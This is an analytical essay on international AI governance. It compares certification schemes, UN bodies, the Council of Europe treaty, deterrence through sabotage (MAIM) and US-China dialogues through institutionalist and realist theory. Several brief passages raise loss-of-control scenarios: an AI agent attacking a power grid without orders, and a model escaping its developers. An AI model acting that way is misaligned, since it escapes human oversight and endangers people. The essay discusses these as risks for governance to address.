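Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would leave the inspection of companies mostly to their own governments and check whether those governments were doing it properly. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, leaving out military and intelligence systems.
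2. Each government puts the standards into law. In one version, developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and so do companies that train on a large scale and data centres with over 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Countries that pass are certified.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
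5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade bans to get its own certificate.

The last step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Because the ban would already be in every member's law, a government that wanted to spare a rule-breaker would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

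Aviation already works partly like this. American regulators can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet those standards. So the two rivals already rely on common rules in one dangerous industry. Countries that can't afford their own AI regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

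The scheme would require a country to regulate dangerous models, but not to hold particular values or be a democracy, so China could qualify. A country could also keep its own rules on matters such as privacy.

Governments may find it hard to agree even on minimum standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty regulate the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model. Most of the others would have to adopt a new kind of rule before they could use a threshold like 10²⁴ operations.

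Dong (2025), writing for a Tsinghua University research centre in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, doubts that a single governance framework is achievable or necessary. Dong argues that states and companies define AI risk in ways that suit them, and would prefer several models of governance to compete and inform one another. This seems sensible for questions such as privacy, where one country's mistake mostly affects that country. This approach is riskier for AI that could help someone start a pandemic, because other countries might not get a chance to learn from the failure.

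The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can stop an aircraft part, but as more companies use AI to write software and design products, almost any import might have been made with the help of uncertified AI. A strict ban could block much of world trade, while a ban with many exceptions might achieve very little. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to develop further.

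They also warn that if a key market left the stronger version, others might follow until it collapsed. No certifying organisation exists. The most important country, the United States, has not joined, and it would fail the version that requires licences. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the president's executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

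### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The United Nations has made more progress with a less ambitious design. It now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions, and a Global Dialogue in which every member state can take part. The General Assembly established the Dialogue by consensus. Neither body can give orders to a government or a company.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The panel presented its first report, which highlighted the concentration of computing power in the United States and China and found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lagged behind their growing abilities. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations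 because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The meeting produced no binding rules, and the delegations did not agree on what rules would be for, though access to AI was a common theme. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by Chinese state media, says that participants stressed safeguarding human rights, but only some did. EJIL: Talk! found explicit references to human rights law in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries.

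The consultations before the meeting showed a similar division. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a reasonable priority for a government whose citizens barely have access to advanced AI. It also suggests a possible bargain in which poorer countries accept safety rules in return for access.

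The UN bodies provide some of what Keohane wants from institutions. They make it easier for governments to meet, and they give countries without large laboratories a better picture of the technology. But the panel reports on AI in general and does not check whether a particular government has kept a promise, which is the information that mattered in the game above. Many governments have also not made promises precise enough to check.

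The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends. The panel has three years. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants called the Geneva meeting the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to assess how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain when a system harms their rights.

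The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, fewer than five had ratified it.

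The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research and development until a system is available for use. Governments must address risks from private companies, but they can do so by applying the convention's obligations to them directly or by taking other measures.

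The convention would be most useful in a case like the Dutch child benefits scandal, which did not need international rules. It requires little on military competition and the secret training of dangerous models, the problems that most need such rules. Governments may have accepted the convention partly because it requires so little on these problems.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much more forceful plan, which he called an "entente", in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). Democracies would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off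 if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer.

Amodei's entente plan has liberal aims, more democracy and widely shared benefits, but it depends on superior power, which is a realist means. Under certification, China could get chips by passing a safety audit and still remain a rival, whereas under the entente it would have to stop competing with the democracies.

Beijing would need a great deal of trust in the coalition to accept permanent military inferiority in exchange for benefits that the coalition could later withdraw. Ikenberry would have the coalition bind itself, perhaps by giving outsiders enforceable rights to the technology, but the essay includes no design for an institution that could do this. Keohane also points out that some institutions are designed to make nonmembers worse off, so cooperation among members does not show that the world as a whole benefits.

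Amodei has since defended the strategy and added limits to it. In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025), he argued that chip controls could decide whether the United States and its allies led alone or shared the lead with China. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he again opposed selling chips to China and suggested that democracies could use part of their lead to develop AI more carefully. He also wrote that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. These limits partly address the worry about what the coalition might become, but someone would still have to enforce them on its most powerful members.

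No coalition of this kind exists, but the United States leads a looser group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration after its June 2026 summit. One new member, Kazakhstan, is not a democracy, so a useful place in the supply chain seems to matter more than shared values.

### Mearsheimer's objection

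The realist John Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. He accepts that rules can discourage cheating, but says liberals overlook another obstacle, relative gains. A state cares about its own gains from an agreement, but also about whether a rival gains more, because the rival could turn the difference into military strength.

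Suppose the United States and China could share safety research that would let both use AI more widely, adding 10 units to American output and 20 to Chinese output. If they care only about absolute gains, both should agree. But if the United States fears what China would do with the extra 10, it may refuse, even if perfect inspections ruled out cheating.

Mearsheimer argues that liberals can't apply this to weapons and exempt trade, because military power depends on economic power. He cites research on international communications, which found that states worried little about cheating and a great deal about relative gains. Another study found the same concern in American policy towards Japan, an ally, on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. AI is at least as important to both the economy and the military as any of these.

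Cheating is also more dangerous in military matters. In the game above, B could punish A the following year. But if a year of secret racing gave A a decisive military advantage, B might never get the chance, and the calculation that favored restraint would no longer hold.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that this makes information more valuable. States that know little about their rivals prepare for the worst, and institutions can make this unnecessary by giving them more information. Institutions can also help states divide the gains from cooperation evenly over time. Keohane and Martin add that Mearsheimer had predicted NATO might disintegrate and the European Community would weaken after the Cold War, yet both were expanding by 1995.

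The failed forecasts are good evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but not that rivals will create new ones. Keohane and Martin say that how much relative gains matter depends on the number of major states and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. They cite Duncan Snidal, who found that relative gains should have little effect when more than two states are involved or the absolute gains are large. AI is a difficult case on the number of states, because two states have most of the compute. It is less clear whether AI favours attack.

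If both governments believed that an uncontrolled AI could kill their citizens, each would gain so much from avoiding one that neither would care much which of them gained slightly more. Relative gains are a much bigger obstacle to a general slowdown, because the leader would lose part of its lead. So institutionalists have a better chance with narrow rules against shared disasters than with broad limits on AI progress, at least while it is possible to have the rules without the limits.

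### Building institutions without the United States

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* partly to explain why the institutions America built after 1945 survived the decline of its dominance. He argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Once officials know one another and rely on the information they exchange, keeping even a flawed arrangement can be better than starting again.

This is less comforting for AI, because most of the institutions still have to be created. American support has also weakened considerably. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States still attended the Geneva Dialogue, but at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

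Other countries could begin without the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start a certification scheme and expand it later. But a group that refused uncertified American AI would lose access to many of the best models, while the United States would lose only some of its customers. In Keohane's account, the terms of an agreement depend on who needs it more, and for now the United States probably needs it less. A group that included the EU and several other large markets would have a stronger bargaining position, particularly if American companies preferred one common standard to many national ones.

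Keohane says that a sudden, severe crisis can also lead states to create institutions without a dominant power. His example is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the oil shock of 1973. An AI disaster might have a similar effect, and governments could act faster if they already had a scientific panel and a detailed certification plan. But governments still have time to build an agency after an oil shortage, whereas the UN panel warns that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on.

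## What do realists propose?

Realists mostly agree on why states fear one another, but they give very different advice. Some want their own country to win the AI race. Others would threaten to sabotage a rival's projects, or strike a bargain with the rival. A few earlier realists, writing about nuclear weapons, concluded that the world needed a single state.

### Why peaceful states arm themselves

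Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The theory explains rivalry by the situation states are in, whatever their leaders' character. For Waltz, the most important features of that situation are that no authority stands above states and that some states are much more powerful than others. Whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship makes little difference in the theory.

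Waltz compares world politics to a market. A baker who always sells bread below cost will go out of business, so the bakers who survive behave much alike. Similarly, states that neglect their defences tend to suffer, and the others copy whichever states do well. A balance of power can form without anyone wanting one, because each state that protects itself against the strongest contributes to it.

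Like Waltz's states, the selfish players in Zhao's imitation test copy whatever works. Waltz expects states to learn that weakness is dangerous, whereas Zhao's players learn that others return their hostility.

Mearsheimer takes the theory further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from five assumptions: states live under anarchy, great powers can hurt one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they act rationally. Waltz had concluded that states should want only enough power to be safe, because too much provokes others to unite against them. Mearsheimer replies that no state can know how much is enough, so the safest position is to be the strongest by far.

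Mearsheimer did not think any state could dominate the whole world, because sending armies across oceans is so hard. He allowed one exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. AI might create another if it could locate every enemy submarine or disable the enemy's missiles, because its owner would no longer have to fear retaliation. It is unclear whether any AI system could do this, but a rival that thinks it possible has reason to worry well before it happens.

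### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that arises even between states with no wish to attack each other. The steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their response makes the first state less safe.

Suppose state A trains an AI to find flaws in the software of its own hospitals and power stations, so that engineers can repair them. State B uses much of the same software. B's generals can see A's new data centre, but they can't see whether A intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. They think there is a 90% chance that A intends only to repair them. If A is hostile, B will lose 100 units unless it has a comparable AI, which it would spend 5 units to build. Without one, B's expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10 units. That is more than the 5 units it would spend, so B builds the AI.

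A's generals know that their own project was defensive, so they see B's project as an unprovoked threat. They enlarge the data centre, and B becomes less confident that A is honest. With these numbers, B would have held back at the start only if it had been more than 95% sure of A's intentions.

In the previous section's game, each country gained by racing even if the other held back. Here both would rather save the 5 units, and each builds only because it is unsure whether the other will. Good enough information could therefore solve the problem without punishment.

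Robert Jervis, in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is reassuring because it can't move. AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since the same model can find a software flaw for a repair team or for a hacker. It is less certain whether AI favours attack, and the answer may change as defenders learn to use it.

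American and Chinese leaders have shown this kind of suspicion even towards calls for restraint. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes how President Trump dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. At least one side must be wrong about whom the warnings help, and possibly both are.

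Export controls have a similar effect. Officials in Washington can see them as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival, but Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect more curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China's effort is probably many years behind. If so, the controls are working for now, but they also give China a reason to end the dependence on US chips that makes them effective.

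### Winning and keeping the lead

The most direct response to these fears is to get ahead in AI and stay ahead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports. The plan combines lighter regulation at home with faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on what China can buy.

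There are roughly three reasons for such a policy. If a state can't be sure what its rivals intend, its own strength protects it more reliably than their promises. Countries that run their hospitals and ministries on American AI will also find it hard to switch to a Chinese supplier or defy Washington. Finally, a long lead gives a country time to be cautious. If it is two years ahead, it can test a model for six months and still be first.

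The policy has continued into 2026. The June executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing also aims to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A presidential memorandum the same month told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

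The United States has also kept rejecting global governance of AI. Kratsios rejected it at the UN in 2025, the United States did so again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (Dallas Express, *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption*, 2026), and Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen in November. This makes sense on realist grounds, since the leader would lose more than the followers from a common limit.

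Other realists have good reasons to doubt the policy. Waltz would expect China and perhaps others to balance against a dominant United States, and China has some means to do so. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the leaders' May 2026 summit, notes that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, including the H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. American industry needs those minerals, so the United States had to bargain even though it had most of the world's compute and China had far less.

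A lead is also poor protection against some of the dangers. If an American company lost control of a very capable model, a two-year lead over Chinese models would not protect Americans. The extra time a lead provides is useful only if somebody uses it to work on safety, and a government afraid of losing the lead will be tempted to use it to go faster. According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The usual argument is the reverse, that leadership gives a country room to adopt guardrails.

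If the policy succeeds, it also gives the rival a reason to act. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, the leader should press on until nobody can threaten it, while everyone else should stop it before it gets that far.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that last point. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

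1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state. A state that built one and lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Both outcomes threaten the survival of rival states, so rivals will not simply watch.
3. Rivals can do something about it. They can spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them.
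4. A government that expects this has little to gain from a dash for superintelligence, so it holds back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, the paper proposes that governments make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also proposes building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, it suggests that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections and report only whether a project broke the rules. This could help with the problem, raised by Trager and colleagues, of human inspectors who carry secrets home.

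In "Superintelligence Strategy", deterrence is one part of a larger plan that also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making more chips at home. So the paper does not object to competition in general, but it opposes a national project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals would notice the project and attack it.

One objection, made by Jason Ross Arnold in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025), is that the attackers may not know when to attack. A missile launch in the Cold War was hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for a dangerous system can look like any other training run, and the decisive advance may be a better algorithm that needs no new building. A rival could miss the real threat, or attack a harmless project in a panic. Proponents answer that projects on this scale need huge facilities and many employees,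 and that AI companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep foreign spies from following their work. That is plausible today, but it means the scheme depends on AI companies' secrecy staying weak.

MAIM works only if each side stays open to attack, but the same strategy asks companies to stop terrorists from stealing their models. It is hard to design security that keeps out terrorists and lets in Chinese intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles, but the United States left the treaty in 2002. A government that calls winning the AI race a security imperative will probably try to protect its data centres as well as it can.

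Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme. An AI developer might recover faster than either country, since it can keep copies of its models in several places. Defenders of MAIM can argue that repeated delays are still valuable, especially if governments use the time to negotiate, though each attack would also make negotiation harder.

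The last major objection is about escalation. Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 20% chance of leaving China permanently subordinate, which it counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 20. Bombing the data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so suppose the expected loss from bombing is 60. Even if bombing were certain to stop the project, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of subordination were above 60%. By the time the evidence was that strong, it might be too late to stop the project.

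*Superintelligence Strategy* responds that states have many options short of bombing. This is true, but the less an attacker stands to lose, the more often an attack is worthwhile. If subordination would be a loss of 100 for Beijing, and a covert cyberattack would certainly stop the project at an expected loss of 5, Beijing should attack whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of subordination. Almost any large American project might meet that threshold. MAIM could therefore produce constant low-level sabotage of ordinary AI development, with each attack giving the victim another reason to retaliate.

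Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since defended MAIM in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025). The best argument for it is probably how it compares with the alternatives. A race to monopoly invites attack anyway, so it may be better for rivals to agree on what would provoke an attack. But such an agreement is already a bargain between rivals, and governments could start by negotiating it without the threats.

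### A bargain between the strongest

Realists expect enemies to cooperate when both sides gain, neither has to trust the other very far, and neither becomes weaker relative to the other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, met these conditions, and it did not require either side to give up a weapon or change its opinion of the other.

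The United States and China have tried something similar for AI. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president, mainly because of how it was staffed. A channel that depends on a few officials can disappear even if both countries still have an interest in it.

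At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. In September, officials held the first AI dialogue under Trump as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

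The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes, are nearly identical except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump dislikes the older term, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text does not use it.

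Describing American aims in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials also see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China can presumably learn about America's too. This need not spoil the talks, since better information is what the two states in the security dilemma lacked.

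Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi appealed more broadly for the two countries to increase their coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xi also warned Trump about Taiwan, so AI was only one part of a larger negotiation.

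Even Bessent's version leaves a lot unspecified. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the start of a campaign. He also did not say what counts as involvement, which could include an officer approving a list of forty targets in twenty seconds, though she would hardly be making the decision.

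Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the governments have not explained how the pledge will work. Even if they did, compliance would be very difficult to check, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a person or a program gave an order. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might not want to admit that a model had escaped its developers' control, particularly if the admission revealed how capable the model was.

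Neither agreement limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. The leaders also disagreed publicly about wider rules at the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The United States is therefore trying to stay ahead while making agreements with China that cover only what does not threaten its lead.

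These modest steps could still matter a lot. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid without orders from anyone, a quick call from Washington might prevent a war. Xi and Trump would both want that call to be possible, whoever was ahead in the AI race. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the agency that the emphasis on such mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

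A larger bargain that limited the most dangerous systems would require both governments to believe that the limits made them safer. It would also leave out most of the world. When a reporter asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China risks little by saying this while the UN cannot bind it, but it does at least recognise that other countries have a claim to take part.

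### Yan Xuetong's moral realism

One of the most influential Chinese theories of international relations is a form of realism, although realism is sometimes treated as a Western way of thinking and Tianxia as the Chinese alternative. Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, rank the moral realism of Yan Xuetong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, alongside Zhao's Tianxia theory in importance. They describe it as an adaptation of classical realism, an older tradition that paid more attention than Waltz did to leaders' judgment. Yan is sceptical of a distinctly Chinese school and wants a theory that applies everywhere.

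In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan asks how a weaker state can overtake a stronger one. He answers with a formula in which political leadership multiplies everything else:

capability = political leadership × (military + economic + cultural strength)

Suppose the dominant state has resources of 100 and poor leadership, scored at 0.8. Multiplying the two gives it a capability of 80. A rising state with resources of 70 and leadership of 1.2 has a capability of 84, which puts it ahead. If compute were the only resource, China would need leadership about seven times as good as America's to make up for the American lead. But China is much closer to the United States in other resources, such as manufacturing.

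Yan uses "morality" mainly to mean that a government keeps its promises and follows accepted norms, because this wins allies. He borrows from the ancient philosopher Xunzi to distinguish three kinds of international leadership. A humane authority follows the norms consistently. A hegemon is loyal to its allies but applies double standards to everyone else, and a tyrant relies on force. Yan adds a fourth kind, which bullies the weak and gives way to the strong.

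This suggests that winning in AI depends partly on being reliable. Suppose a country persuades thirty others to run their hospitals on its models, then cuts one country off during a tariff dispute. The supplier still has all its compute, but the other twenty-nine will start looking for a replacement. Yan's advice would apply as much to Washington as to Beijing.

The theory's weakness is that leadership is hard to measure separately from success. If a state rises, we can always say afterwards that its leaders were good. A state that behaves well in order to rise may also stop once it has risen. For example, a government could treat its partners well for ten years, then exploit them once an AI lead made their support unnecessary. Yan's world still has no authority above states to prevent this, which is where he differs most from Zhao.

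### Realists who wanted a world state

Some realists concluded that the world needed such an authority. Hans Morgenthau, probably the most influential realist of the 1940s and 1950s, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that permanent peace was impossible without a world state, but that the world of his day could not create one. A state depends on people who are loyal enough to it to accept decisions that go against them, and humanity had no such loyalty to a world state. He thought diplomacy might slowly build the community that a world state would need. Nuclear weapons later made him more convinced that the nation-state was out of date.

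Herz, who had named the security dilemma, argued in 1957 that people had accepted the authority of territorial states because a state's borders and armies formed a hard shell that protected those inside. Bombers and missiles carrying nuclear weapons could pass over the shell and destroy everything within it. Herz was more cautious than Morgenthau about world government. He hoped that governments would first reduce the immediate danger and then come to put the interests of humanity ahead of national ones. By 1968 he had concluded that the territorial state was more durable than he had expected.

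Morgenthau and Herz's reasoning carries over to AI quite well. If a model trained abroad could escape and cause a disaster anywhere, no national army could keep it out. They reach a conclusion close to Zhao's, that security has to start from the world, but because they argue from fear and self-interest, the idea is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. However, Morgenthau, like Zhao, had no route for putting it into practice.

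Waltz thought a world government would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. If states believed one was coming, each would fight to control it, so the prospect would invite them to prepare for a "world civil war". The Baruch Plan supports at least his doubts. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. But the United States meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Washington and Beijing would have the same argument over who should give up dangerous AI projects first, and the country in the lead would again be asking the other to trust it.

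Waltz could also point to the decades since, in which deterrence has prevented nuclear war without a world state. Luck may have helped, given how close the superpowers came to war in 1962. More importantly, nuclear deterrence works on governments that can decide not to fire. Threats might stop the United States or China from using an AI system as a weapon, but they would not stop a system that neither government controlled.

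## Is the Chinese government building a Tianxia order for AI?

Zhao wants an authority above states to have the final say over dangers that threaten everyone, though neither he nor Morgenthau had a route to one. Official Chinese policy is close to the opposite of Zhao's theory on this point. The government has led the founding of an international organisation for AI, and President Xi Jinping often talks about humanity's shared future in words that resemble Zhao's, but in the documents behind the speeches the government mostly defends the independence of states.

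### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the text it later submitted to a UN commission, China (2025) describes AI governance as a common task for the world's countries that concerns the fate of all humanity. Zhao would probably like the reference to all humanity, but the initiative mostly develops the idea of a task shared by countries. China writes that anyone who supplies AI abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws, that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs, and that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system.

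China then took these ideas to the United Nations. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Carnegie Endowment). No country voted against it. China and Zambia also chair a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that works on AI skills in poorer countries.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed WAICO at the same event. The plan lists respect for sovereignty among its six principles and calls the UN the "main channel" for global rules. On 1 September, Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative, which covers much more than AI. Its first principle is sovereign equality. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), an article for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily, describes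 the initiative's purpose as strengthening existing institutions, with the UN at the centre, rather than replacing them.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The annual Shanghai conference on AI opened the next day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, which means that many of the governments that came to Shanghai did not sign.

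Xi told the conference that founding WAICO was a way to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, summarises the four themes of his speech. Xi wanted countries to share technology openly, humans to keep control of AI, civilisations to learn from one another, and governments to write global rules by consensus, with an important role for the UN. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new regional centres for applying AI. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which was clearly aimed at American export controls.

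Six more countries (Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Tanzania and Dominica joined around the same time, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. That brought the total to 37. In remarks published by Xinhua on 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman gave the number as 38 but didn't name the newest member.

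The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the 37 countries that SESEC names, 29 are in Asia or Africa. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country.

### What WAICO can do

Under WAICO's founding agreement, members aim to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't, and deal with its risks together. The more specific tasks are mostly practical. They include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source software and aligning technical standards, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, so it has no role in the arms competition that worries realists.

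The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. The Council first seeks consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the minimum attendance would be 26, and 18 of those could carry a vote. China has no veto under these rules, so a coalition of smaller countries could outvote it.

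WAICO could also start very small, because the agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it, and two members would then be enough for a meeting. One vote could pass a decision, as Magliveras warns, but only if the other member abstained, because two-thirds of two is more than one. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. Three days later, the foreign ministry still described WAICO as under preparation.

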